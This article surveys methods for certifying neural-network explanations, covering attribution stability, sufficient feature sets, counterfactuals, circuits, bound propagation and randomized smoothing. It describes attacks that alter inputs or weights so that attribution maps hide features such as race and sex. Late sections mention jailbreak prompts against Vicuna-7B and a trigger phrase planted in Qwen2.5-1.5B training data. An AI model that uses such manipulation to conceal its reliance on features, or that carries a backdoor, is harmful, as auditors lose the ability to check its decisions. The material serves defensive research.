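# Certifying explanations of neural networks: which guarantees are worth having and how to measure them

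## What an explanation claims and what a certificate proves

A neural network classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, by computing a long chain of weighted sums. Automated training sets the weights, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network chose a particular label. An explanation is a human-readable statement of why a network gave an output, or how it computes that output. Doctors, lenders and regulators want explanations so that they can check or contest a decision, and engineers want them for finding faults.

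Most explanation methods come with no guarantee. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have tried to attach a proof to explanations, using techniques from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware. Such a proof, called a certificate, establishes that a stated property holds for every member of a stated set, or holds with a stated probability. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) surveys certification and explanation together, and recommends accepting the computation involved when the application is safety-critical or security-critical. At FM 2026, a formal-methods conference held in Tokyo in May 2026, a group led from the University of Lugano taught a tutorial on explanations with provable guarantees, which they contrasted with earlier statistical methods.

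### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier is a function f that takes d numbers, the features, and returns one score per class. The label is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the label is positive when f(x) is above 0. Most of the networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear except where some ReLU switches on or off, so the graph of f consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

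The input gradient contains the partial derivative of the score with respect to each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the gradient equals the weights and is the same everywhere. In a deep network it is only a local slope and can mislead. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x alone produced the output. Integrated gradients, a popular remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input (such as a black image) to the actual one.

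### Four explanations as claims that could be false

By itself, a heatmap over a photograph makes no claim that evidence could contradict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that heatmaps often serve as descriptive aids that help intuition but are never open to refutation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) says that a list of scores alone is not an explanation, but can be evidence for a hypothesis about the model, which someone has to state. An explanation must also be stated as an exact claim about the model before anyone can certify it. That claim can be correct even if the model is wrong about the world.

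An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each feature a score for how much it mattered to an output. People can make several claims about the same map. One is that the scores equal the gradient at x, which is true by construction and of little interest. A stronger claim is attribution stability, which means that the map would change little for any input close to x. A single nearby input with the same label and a very different map refutes it. The claim most readers have in mind is that the model relies on the high-scoring features. This is a claim of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation agrees with what the model does, and it is much harder to state precisely.

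A clearer claim is that a set S of features is sufficient, meaning that the label never changes while the features in S keep their values in x and all the others vary within a permitted range. One permitted input that agrees with x on S but gets another label disproves the claim. The idea comes from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) connects it to prime implicants, which are minimal sets of conditions that force a conclusion, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), among others, uses the term "abductive explanations". The set of all features is trivially sufficient, so the more interesting claim is that S is sufficient and no feature can be dropped from it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) calls such a set optimal. Proving optimality requires, for each feature in S, a concrete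 input that gets a different label when that feature is also allowed to vary.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates the counterfactual explanation with a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once. That no smaller change would have worked is a stronger claim, because it rules out every nearer input. Wachter and colleagues doubt that the smallest change is always the most helpful one to report, since some features are harder for a person to change than others. The loan example also implies that the bank's model will be the same when the applicant returns with the higher income.

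The last kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to be responsible for a behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the network as a graph of components, keep the circuit, and fix everything else at constant values, which is called patching. The claim is that for every input in a region, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ. Most circuit-finding methods check this only on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could make circuits found this way disagree with the full network.

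### The attacks that started the field

Interest in proof grew out of demonstrations that attribution maps were easy to change. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched iteratively for small pixel changes to 512 correctly classified ImageNet images that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. The attack worked on all three attribution methods they tested, though integrated gradients was the most resistant. Even random noise of the same size left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 top-scoring pixels before and after.

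*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that altering an image can produce a chosen explanation map, not just a disturbed one. In one example, an altered picture of a dog has a map that matches a cat's. In another, the map spells out that it was manipulated. Across six explanation methods, with 100 images for each, no classification changed, and the median shift in the network's output was around 0.001. The paper attributes the weakness to curvature. The surface on which the output stays constant bends sharply, and the gradient, which is perpendicular to that surface, changes direction with it. In ReLU networks, the bending happens all at once, at the kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, so crossing a kink barely changes the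 prediction but makes the attribution jump.

The third attack changed the network's weights and left the inputs alone. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained three standard image networks a little further, with a penalty that pushed their explanation maps towards something uninformative, such as the border of the picture. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, explanation method and type of manipulation, the attack worked on more than half of 10,000 test images. Top-1 accuracy fell by around 2 percentage points, and by at most 3.1. The paper's motivating example is an income classifier whose map gave high importance to race and sex. The extra training removed both features from the map and left accuracy essentially unchanged.

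These attacks have different effects. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after their pixel changes, because the network itself behaves differently at the two points. Heo and colleagues produced maps that were wrong. When they disturbed pixels in the order given by the original map, the manipulated network's predictions degraded just as the original's had, so it was still using the same evidence. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the new map degraded the predictions less than a random order did. Stability would rule out the pixel attack, but a stable map can still fail to show what the model uses. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends these attacks to models that combine images and text.

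### The four parts of a certificate

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) argues from the record of defences for predictions that a defence against known attacks does not guarantee protection against stronger ones, and proposes a proof instead. Its certificate has the parts that any certificate needs: a claim, a perturbation set, a proof procedure and a stated strength.

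The claim is that, for each feature i, the largest and smallest values of the partial derivative over a perturbation set differ by at most δᵢ. A perturbation set is the collection of inputs, weights, data or activations for which the claim must hold. Wicker and colleagues use two. One lets each feature move by up to ε, which addresses the attack on pixels. The other lets each weight move by up to a fraction γ of its own size, which addresses the attack on weights only if the attacker stays within γ. The mathematics does not determine ε or γ. A proof over a tiny set can be easy but worthless, while a proof over a huge set may be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be useful.

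The proof procedure usually relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property over a perturbation set and returns proved, refuted or unknown. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a verifier can settle whether any input in the set changes the output, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The basic technique is bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values to get a range that contains every possible result. If that range is too wide to decide the question, the verifier can split a ReLU into its on and off cases and try again on each. This is called branch and bound, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Wicker and colleagues also pass ranges backwards through the gradient calculation. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the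 full network, feed both the same input, and use an ordinary verifier to bound the difference. According to *Verified SHAP* (2026), researchers until recently used verifiers only for explanations closely tied to the robustness of predictions. That paper bounds exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.

A worst-case certificate covers every member of the set, while a weaker, probabilistic one allows exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) relaxes sufficiency in this way, requiring the label to stay the same only for a large enough share of the values the other features could take. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) does something similar for counterfactuals that must remain valid after the model changes. A probability can also come from the method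 of proof. Randomized smoothing runs a method on many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote, which holds except for a small chance that the sample was unlucky.

A sound method never certifies a false property, and a complete one never returns "unknown". The bounds of Wicker and colleagues are sound but not complete, so the true range of the gradient may be much narrower than the computed one. A complete verifier becomes incomplete in practice when it has a time limit, and an "unknown" result is no evidence that the claim is false.

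### One point, several answers

A classifier with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) − 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1 and the label is positive when f is above 0. A ReLU network with two hidden units computes f exactly, because max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for features in this range. At the point (0.80, 0.78), the score is 0.30.

Here x1 is the larger feature, so the score follows x1 alone and the gradient is (1, 0). As an attribution map, this gives x1 all the credit. Swapping the two values moves each feature by 0.02 and leaves the score at 0.30, but the gradient becomes (0, 1). Integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the reference also changes, from (0.80, 0) to (0, 0.80), because the line from the origin to either point stays on one side of the diagonal.

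| Claim at (0.80, 0.78) | What may vary | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is (1, 0) | both features | changes below 0.01 each |
| The label is positive | both features | changes below 0.30 each |
| x1 = 0.80 is sufficient | x2 | the whole range, 0 to 1 |
| x2 = 0.78 is sufficient | x1 | the whole range, 0 to 1 |

The gradient can change at a radius of only 0.01, because lowering x1 and raising x2 by that amount makes them meet at 0.79, on the kink. Past that radius each partial derivative can be anything from 0 to 1, its full range on this square, so a certificate of its range would be vacuous. The label holds up to a radius thirty times as large, where both features can drop to 0.50. With x1 fixed at 0.80, the score cannot fall below 0.30 whatever the value of x2, and with x2 fixed at 0.78, it cannot fall below 0.28 whatever the value of x1. Each feature is therefore sufficient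 alone, including x2, which the map scores at zero. This is consistent with the gradient, which describes a tiny change to one feature with the other held still, while sufficiency allows the other feature to take any value. A proof that the gradient is (1, 0) within 0.01 does not show whether x2 alone is enough to keep the label. That requires a proof over the full range of x1.

The counterfactual is different again, because both features must fall to 0.50 or less to flip the label. Lowering only x1, the one feature the map highlights, is not enough, since x2 remains at 0.78. If distance means the largest change to any one feature, (0.50, 0.50) is a nearest input that flips the label.

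A circuit explanation keeps the unit ReLU(x2) and freezes the other at zero, leaving x2 − 0.5, which does not depend on x1. The circuit's output differs from the network's by 0.02 at the input point and by at most 0.05 when neither feature moves by more than 0.015, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the claim holds within a radius of 0.015. Unlike the other explanations, this one depends on how the network computes its output. Another network could compute the same maximum as the average of the two features plus half their absolute difference, and its circuits would be different.

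The certified radius can also be smaller than the true one. Suppose both features may move by 0.29. Plain bound propagation gives lower bounds of 0.49 for ReLU(x2) and 0 for the other unit, so its lower bound on the score is −0.01 and the verifier returns "unknown". The label does hold, because x1 never drops below 0.51, and splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 proves it. The score is x1 − 0.5 if x1 is larger and x2 − 0.5 if x2 is larger, so it is at least 0.01 in both cases. Without the split, the method certifies the label only for changes below 0.28. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the exact radius as intractable to compute for networks of realistic size. For such networks, a certified radius is a lower bound, and only an input that breaks the claim can limit how far the true radius lies above it.

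## Proving that an attribution map stays the same

An attribution map built from the gradient is stable near an input if the gradient barely changes there. Bound propagation can therefore prove stability by computing bounds that contain every gradient the perturbation set can produce. It certifies the network's own gradient, but so far it has needed small networks with special training. The other established method, randomized smoothing, replaces the map with a vote or an average over noisy copies of the input, which a small shift of the input can change only by a limited amount. This works on ordinary image classifiers, but it certifies the smoothed map, not the original.

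### Enclosing every possible gradient

Wicker and colleagues certify that the range of each partial derivative is at most δᵢ wide. They call an explanation δ-input-robust if this holds while the input varies, and δ-model-robust if it holds while the weights vary. The derivatives can be those of the predicted class's score, another class's score or a loss function. The certificate gives one interval per feature, and together the intervals form a box E that contains every map an attacker can reach within the permitted set.

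The method computes outer limits for these intervals in two sweeps.

The forward sweep starts from the box of inputs. The centre of a weighted sum of intervals is the weighted sum of their centres, and its half-width is the sum of their half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The weights can be intervals too. If a weight has centre a and half-width r, and an activation has centre b and half-width s, their product lies within |a|s + r|b| + rs of ab. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the result.

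The backward sweep applies the chain rule to intervals. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if the forward interval of its input lies above zero, 0 if it lies below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero. The method multiplies two intervals by taking the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. Both sweeps together take about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. The bounds are sound because no step drops a possible value.

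The gradient of the two-feature network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, can be certified as constant near the point (0.80, 0.78). If each feature moves by up to 0.005, x2 stays between 0.775 and 0.785, and x1 − x2 stays between 0.01 and 0.03. Both intervals are positive, so both ReLUs have slope 1. The derivative for x1 is the slope of the second ReLU, and the derivative for x2 is the slope of the first minus that of the second. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) throughout this box, and its certified range has zero width.

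At a radius of 0.02, x1 − x2 runs from −0.02 to 0.06. The bounds therefore allow the slope of the second unit, and with it each derivative, to be anything from 0 to 1, so the computed box is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Away from the kink, the gradient takes only two values, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are opposite corners of that box. The box is loose because it bounds each feature's derivative separately, losing the fact that one derivative is 1 exactly when the other is 0. Better arithmetic would not shrink it, because each derivative does take both extreme values. Branch and bound would recover the two points by splitting on the sign of x1 − x2, though this takes the usual extra computation.

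The same network also illustrates the definition for weights. If every weight may change by up to 1%, the input to the second unit stays between 0.004 and 0.036. The derivative for x1 then lies between about 0.98 and 1.02, and the derivative for x2 between −0.04 and 0.04. If every weight may change by up to 2.5%, the interval for the second unit's input includes zero and the certificate fails.

Wicker and colleagues use the box of gradients E to test whether an attack can succeed. They measure the difference between two maps by their mean squared error and set a threshold τ. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a map within τ of a chosen one. The test finds the point of E closest to this target by moving each entry of the target to the nearest value in the matching interval. If that point is more than τ from the target, no attack within the set can succeed. In an untargeted attack, the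 attacker wants any map more than τ from the original. The test takes the end of each interval farther from the original value and certifies the explanation if the resulting map is still within τ of the original.

In the example at radius 0.02, the box contains the target (1, 1), which gives both features full credit, so the test cannot rule it out. Leaving aside the kink, the closest map that any input produces has an error of 0.5. The untargeted test is exact here because a real input produces (0, 1), the farthest point of the box from (1, 0).

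### What stability costs in accuracy

Ordinary training tends to produce networks whose boxes are too wide to pass either test. Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the box to the ordinary training loss L, giving L + α Σ δᵢ, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce the width. The penalty reaches zero only if the gradient is constant over the whole input region, meaning the network is linear there. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, larger training radii gave straighter boundaries between the classes, until the classifier was linear everywhere.

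How much this lowers accuracy depends on the data. On two financial datasets, Adult (predicting income) and German Credit (predicting credit rating), the attacker tried to push gender into the five features with the largest gradients. Only the width penalty produced certificates, and accuracy did not drop. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the attacker tried to move the map into a corner of the image, test accuracy fell by about 2 points for every 0.01 added to the training radius. For fully connected networks, the MNIST certificate covers the entire input space, so no image moves the map into a corner. This suggests that these networks had become close to linear.

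The medical datasets were harder. Wicker and colleagues trained with radii of 0.01 for both inputs and weights and tested at 0.025. Accuracy fell by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), by 5% on DermaMNIST (skin conditions) and by 20% on BloodMNIST (blood cells), but the share of BloodMNIST images with an input certificate rose from 0% to 73%. Better tuning might reduce the drop in accuracy.

The ordinary PneumoniaMNIST network resisted the attacks well but received no useful certificate. The network may be stable, with bounds too loose to show it, or a stronger attack might succeed, and the method cannot tell these cases apart. Training for certified predictions, a more common goal, narrows the range of the gradient considerably, but on PneumoniaMNIST it left the range about 100 times wider than the width penalty did. A simpler penalty on the size of the gradient came second, with some certificates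 at smaller radii.

Wicker and colleagues also tested whether their networks expose bias more clearly. They built biased training sets by relabeling a random share of the majority group as positive and the same share of the minority group as negative, and measured how much of the total gradient fell on the sensitive feature. As the share of altered labels grew, more of the gradient fell on that feature in the networks with the width penalty than in the others. Wicker and colleagues think local linearity is the likely cause, and they advise using the measure only alongside a full fairness evaluation. The result is encouraging, but because the networks were trained separately, a larger gradient share could mean either that the gradient reveals bias more clearly or that the network relies more on the feature.

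The method handles fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU or similar activations, and it has worked on convolutional networks with over half a million parameters. It does not handle pooling or batch normalization, which are standard parts of image networks, and its bounds become too loose to be useful on VGG16, a large image classifier from 2014. Training for stability without a certificate also has scaling problems. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), curvature penalties and adversarial training both approximate second derivatives, which takes prohibitive amounts of time and memory for large models. The paper proposes lowering the curvature indirectly instead.

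A user who retrains a network to get a certificate ends up with an explanation of a different, more linear network. To avoid this, we would need bounds tight enough to certify the gradients of networks that are as large as deployed classifiers and weren't trained to be certifiable.

### A faster estimate that assumes linearity

Enclosing the gradient scales poorly because the enclosure must cover the whole perturbation set. In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong (2023) use only H, the matrix of the map's derivatives at the input x. For a gradient map, H contains the second derivatives of the score. If the map changes linearly near x, an input change of length ε changes the map by at most ξε, where ξ is the largest singular value of H (the maximum factor by which H can stretch a vector).

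A ReLU network has no useful H because its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the formula would always give zero change in the map. Wang and Kong therefore replace ReLU with softplus, the smooth curve (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. The formula still assumes linearity, which can fail, as the two-feature example shows. With β = 100 and an input change of length 0.02, the formula limits the change in the gradient to 0.42, but moving the point that distance straight towards the kink changes the gradient by 0.82.

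In Wang and Kong's experiments with changes limited by their Euclidean length, up to 6.2% of attacked maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) fell outside the bound, compared with at most 0.42% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Wang and Kong then multiplied each bound by a correction factor, found by computing the map at the point where the linear formula predicts the largest change. No attacked map exceeded the corrected bound. The experiments involved over 10 million attacks in total, so the corrected bound is a useful indicator of which models are more stable. It remains an estimate, because the map is computed at only one point and could change more at others in the set.

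### Letting noisy copies vote

Randomized smoothing turns any function f that returns a label into a new function g, without analysing the inside of the network. The label g returns at x is the one f returns most often on copies of x with random noise added. The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every feature. *Certified Circuits* (2026) states the idea for any random alteration and uses it to stabilize the choice of components in a circuit.

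Shifting x by a small vector δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Suppose a share p of the copies at x vote for the winning label. In the worst case, the inputs with that label fill exactly one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift moves the cloud towards the other side. The share then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

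where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. No other function f can lose more votes. The winning label therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two labels the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the share of the winner and p_B that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019.

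Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the user draws n noisy copies, counts the votes and works with a cautious lower estimate of p. The guarantee then holds except with a small probability α. The method works with any architecture because it only needs to run the network. For certified predictions, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing seems to scale to larger models and datasets than exact verification, and to certify more of the models' correct predictions.

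### Certifying one pixel at a time

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, convert the scores in an attribution map to labels so that they can take a vote for each pixel. They label the K% of pixels with the highest scores 1 and the rest 0. They run the attribution method on n noisy copies of the image and count the 1s and 0s for each pixel. The procedure certifies a pixel as important if its share of 1s exceeds a threshold τ, which is at least 0.5, and as unimportant if its share of 0s exceeds τ. Otherwise, it abstains. Every certified pixel has a share above τ, so they all have the same radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

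For the two-feature network, setting K to 50% gives a 1 to whichever feature has the larger gradient. That feature is x1 in every noisy copy where x1 is still larger than x2. The table shows the results at (0.80, 0.78) with τ = 0.75, assuming exact vote shares.

| Noise σ | Share of votes for x1 | Result | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | x1 certified as important | 0.0067 |
| 0.02 | 76% | x1 certified as important | 0.0135 |
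| 0.03 | 68% | abstains | none |
| 0.15 | 54% | abstains | none |

The true radius is 0.0141, the Euclidean distance from the point to the kink. More noise increases the certified radius for a given share of votes, but it also brings the vote closer to a tie. At σ = 0.02 the certified radius nearly equals the true radius, and with slightly more noise the certificate disappears.

Strictly, only the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same within R, although Anani and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering the certified label. With σ = 0.02, moving the point a little towards the kink brings the share of x1 below 75%, and a second run of the procedure there would abstain. Apart from sampling error, a second run within R cannot certify the opposite label.

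The paper's default settings for images are σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, n = 100 and α = 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, the certified radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. This is small for an image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 1.52, fifteen times the radius. Within it, an attacker can make a visible change to one or two pixels or a minute change to all of them.

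Raising τ to 0.95 would increase the radius to 0.25, but at that setting no pixels were certified for any of the attribution methods, because 100 samples are too few. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95% would get all 100 votes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This exceeds the permitted 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Certifying a single pixel would take at least 135 samples, and more are needed for the certificates of all 50,176 pixels in an image to hold simultaneously.

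Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, from ResNet-18 to the transformer ViT-B/16, with three measures:

- The first is the share of pixels that receive a certificate of either kind.
- For localization, they joined four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in the right picture.
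- For faithfulness, they deleted the certified pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell.

RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best overall. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the effects on the output. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs by fixed rules. When the methods explained the input pixels directly, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels and LRP the second highest. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input both had shares close to zero. At K = 10%, RISE and LRP placed nearly all their certified pixels in the right picture. In the deletion test on the input, they caused the steepest fall in confidence after the first step.

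The first measure can be misleading, as results at the network's last spatial layer show. There the plain gradient and its variant guided backpropagation were among the most certifiable methods on ResNet-18 because they produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. Their localization was no better than chance. Deleting their certified pixels still made the network's confidence collapse, probably because removing a grid of pixels damages any picture.

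These experiments used only 100 images, and two of the classifiers recognized all of them with high confidence, so the scores may be worse on difficult images. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. RISE runs the network on 6,000 masked images to make a single map, so mapping 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs.

The larger gap is between the smoothed map and the original. At (0.80, 0.78) the network's gradient is (1, 0), but the average gradient over noisy copies with σ = 0.15 is about (0.54, 0.46). The smoothed map arguably describes the situation better, because the two features are almost interchangeable there, but a certificate for it does not make the original map stable. No theorem could show that the two maps are always close, since they are far apart near a kink. A user who wants the guarantee has to show people the smoothed map, and then needs separate evidence that it describes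 the classifier, which makes its decision on the image without noise.

### Averaging the scores

Voting discards the size of the scores, which averaging the maps of the noisy copies would keep. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. The balls around two nearby inputs overlap, so the averages can differ only because of points that lie in one ball but not the other. If no single map has a norm greater than M, the average changes by at most a = M·V_U/V_S, where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the total volume of the parts that don't overlap.

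Smoothing does not seem to harm the maps. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, ordinary and smoothed integrated gradients had almost the same localization scores, 0.402 and 0.409. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, smoothing more than doubled the rank correlation between the maps before and after an attack, from 0.17 to 0.38. On networks already trained against such attacks, smoothing made little difference or lowered the correlation slightly.

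Wang and Kong use the limit a on the change to derive a floor for the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If c is the length of the original average, their theorem puts the similarity at no less than c/√(c² + a²). This floor is too high because it treats a change perpendicular to the map as the worst case, while a change of the same size that also shortens the map can turn it further. With c = 1 and a = 0.8, a perpendicular change leaves a similarity of 0.78, but one that also shortens the map can lower it to 0.60. The correct floor is √(1 − a²/c²), and it exists only if a is smaller than c.

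The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample to the published theorem. The average slope within r = 0.5 of x is 0.6 at x = 0.3 and −0.4 at x = −0.2. These averages have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1, below the theorem's lower bound of 0.51.

This error undermines the reported certificates. Wang and Kong give floors between 0.17 and 0.64 for MNIST and ImageNet, but their formula yields values below 0.71 only when a is larger than c, where nothing is certain. High dimension makes the problem worse, because even balls that are close together share little volume. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share only about 5% of their volume. The limit on the change is then 1.9 times M, while the average map cannot be longer than M. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting and found none below the claimed floor.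 The floors may therefore hold for these networks, but the theorem does not prove them.

They also tried center smoothing, an older method for functions with complex outputs. On MNIST, its upper bounds on one minus the cosine similarity ranged from 1.2 to 2.0, too loose to exclude even a perpendicular map, which has a value of 1. A useful certificate for averaged scores needs a much tighter limit on how far the average can move than the volume argument gives. Until someone finds one, the pixel votes are the firmer result, although they cover only which pixels rank highest.

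### Language models and other large networks

The attacks in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* work on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The pixel votes treat the attribution method as a black box, so the theory would apply to CLIP, but each map would require many runs. Gaussian noise is less natural for text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01.

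*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) hides words instead. It explains a classifier that already works by voting. The classifier runs a base model on many random subsets of the words in a text and returns the most common label. A word's score is the share of all subsets that contain it and vote for the winning label, divided by the number of words in a subset. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the votes and rank the words in the same order as their Shapley values, which take far more computation. The scores need almost no extra computation, since the votes already exist.

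Their certificate addresses an attack that none of the methods above cover. The attacker changes a few words to flip the label and tries to keep those words out of the explanation. Suppose the method hides 80% of the words. Any single word then appears in only a fifth of the subsets, and altering it can change only their votes. To flip the label, the attacker must move enough votes to the new label, and each vote that moves raises an altered word's score for that label. Wang and Jia use this to derive a lower bound on how many altered words appear among the e highest-scoring ones.

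They report these guarantees for BERT, a language model from 2018, on film reviews and news articles, with 10,000 subsets per text and 99% confidence. The certified share of altered words rises as the list of reported words gets longer and falls as the attacker changes more words. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, they measured only how well the scores worked in practice against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Of the ten highest-scoring words, 66% belonged to the harmful request for one kind of jailbreak and 38% for another.

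In this approach, the same votes produce the label and the scores, so there is no mismatch between the smoothed and the original map. But the user has to deploy the voting classifier, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs per input, and the certificate does not cover the base model alone.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, include a language model but give only a weaker, statistical guarantee. They measure how much an explanation changes between sampled neighbouring inputs and use held-out data to set a limit that new cases should rarely exceed. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, so it does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst neighbour.

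In the language-model experiment, they adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict which Telegram messages people forward most. They summarized its integrated gradients as one list of word weights and tracked how far that list drifted from a reference version. This checks the model as a whole but not the map for an individual message. They also planted a trigger phrase in the training data. The attack succeeded in up to 99% of cases, while the model's prediction certificate on clean data looked the same as before. This is a reason to want guarantees about explanations as well.

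Neither result provides a worst-case certificate for an individual map of a single large language model used without a voting ensemble. Wang and Jia list provably secure attribution for general models as future work.

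## Proving that a few input features are enough

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on the network's labels, not its gradients, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The open problems are how many checks are needed, how long each one takes, and how large the resulting sets are.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Most verifiers check sufficiency within a radius ε, holding the named features fixed and letting each of the others move by at most ε. In work that grew out of robustness, a set that passes this test is called a robust explanation. A sufficient set is minimal, or "optimal" in De Palma and Urban's terminology, if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A smallest explanation has the fewest features of any sufficient set. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal one can be several times larger.

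Which features are sufficient depends on the radius ε. If every input within ε gets the same label, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no features. In the two-feature example, max(x1, x2) − 0.5 at (0.80, 0.78), this is true for any ε below 0.30. If the features can vary over the full range from 0 to 1, the explanation needs either x1 or x2.

The standard way to find a minimal explanation is the deletion algorithm:

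1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free the next feature in some chosen order, so that it can vary by up to ε together with all the features already freed.
3. Run the verifier. If it proves that the label cannot change, leave the feature free. If it finds an input with another label, fix the feature again for good.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

With a complete verifier, one pass over the features gives a minimal explanation. The set of free features only grows, so if freeing a feature at an early step allowed an input that changes the label, freeing it at the end would still allow that input. Every fixed feature is therefore still necessary given the final free set. The pass takes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

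The order in which features are tried affects the result. In the two-feature example with the full range, trying x1 first frees it and leaves {x2} as the explanation, while trying x2 first leaves {x1}. Most implementations therefore start with the features that seem least important, which may free more features overall.

### What a timeout does to an explanation

A verifier needs a time limit on all but small networks, so the algorithm needs a rule for features on which time runs out. Keeping them fixed is safe because it never makes the algorithm report an insufficient set as sufficient, but it makes the explanation longer. Loose bounds also lengthen explanations. At ε = 0.29, plain bound propagation cannot prove that the two-feature classifier's label stays the same, so the algorithm frees x1 and then keeps x2, although neither feature is needed.

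De Palma and Urban illustrate the problem with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. They set ε to 0.6 and go through the features in order. In one run they fix a feature after a timeout, and in the other they leave it free.

| Feature | Run that fixes timed-out features | Run that leaves them free |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | proved free | proved free |
| x6 | counterexample | counterexample |
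| x7 | timeout | timeout |
| x8 | proved free | counterexample |
| x9 | timeout | counterexample |
| Explanation | x6, x7, x9 | x6, x7, x8, x9 |

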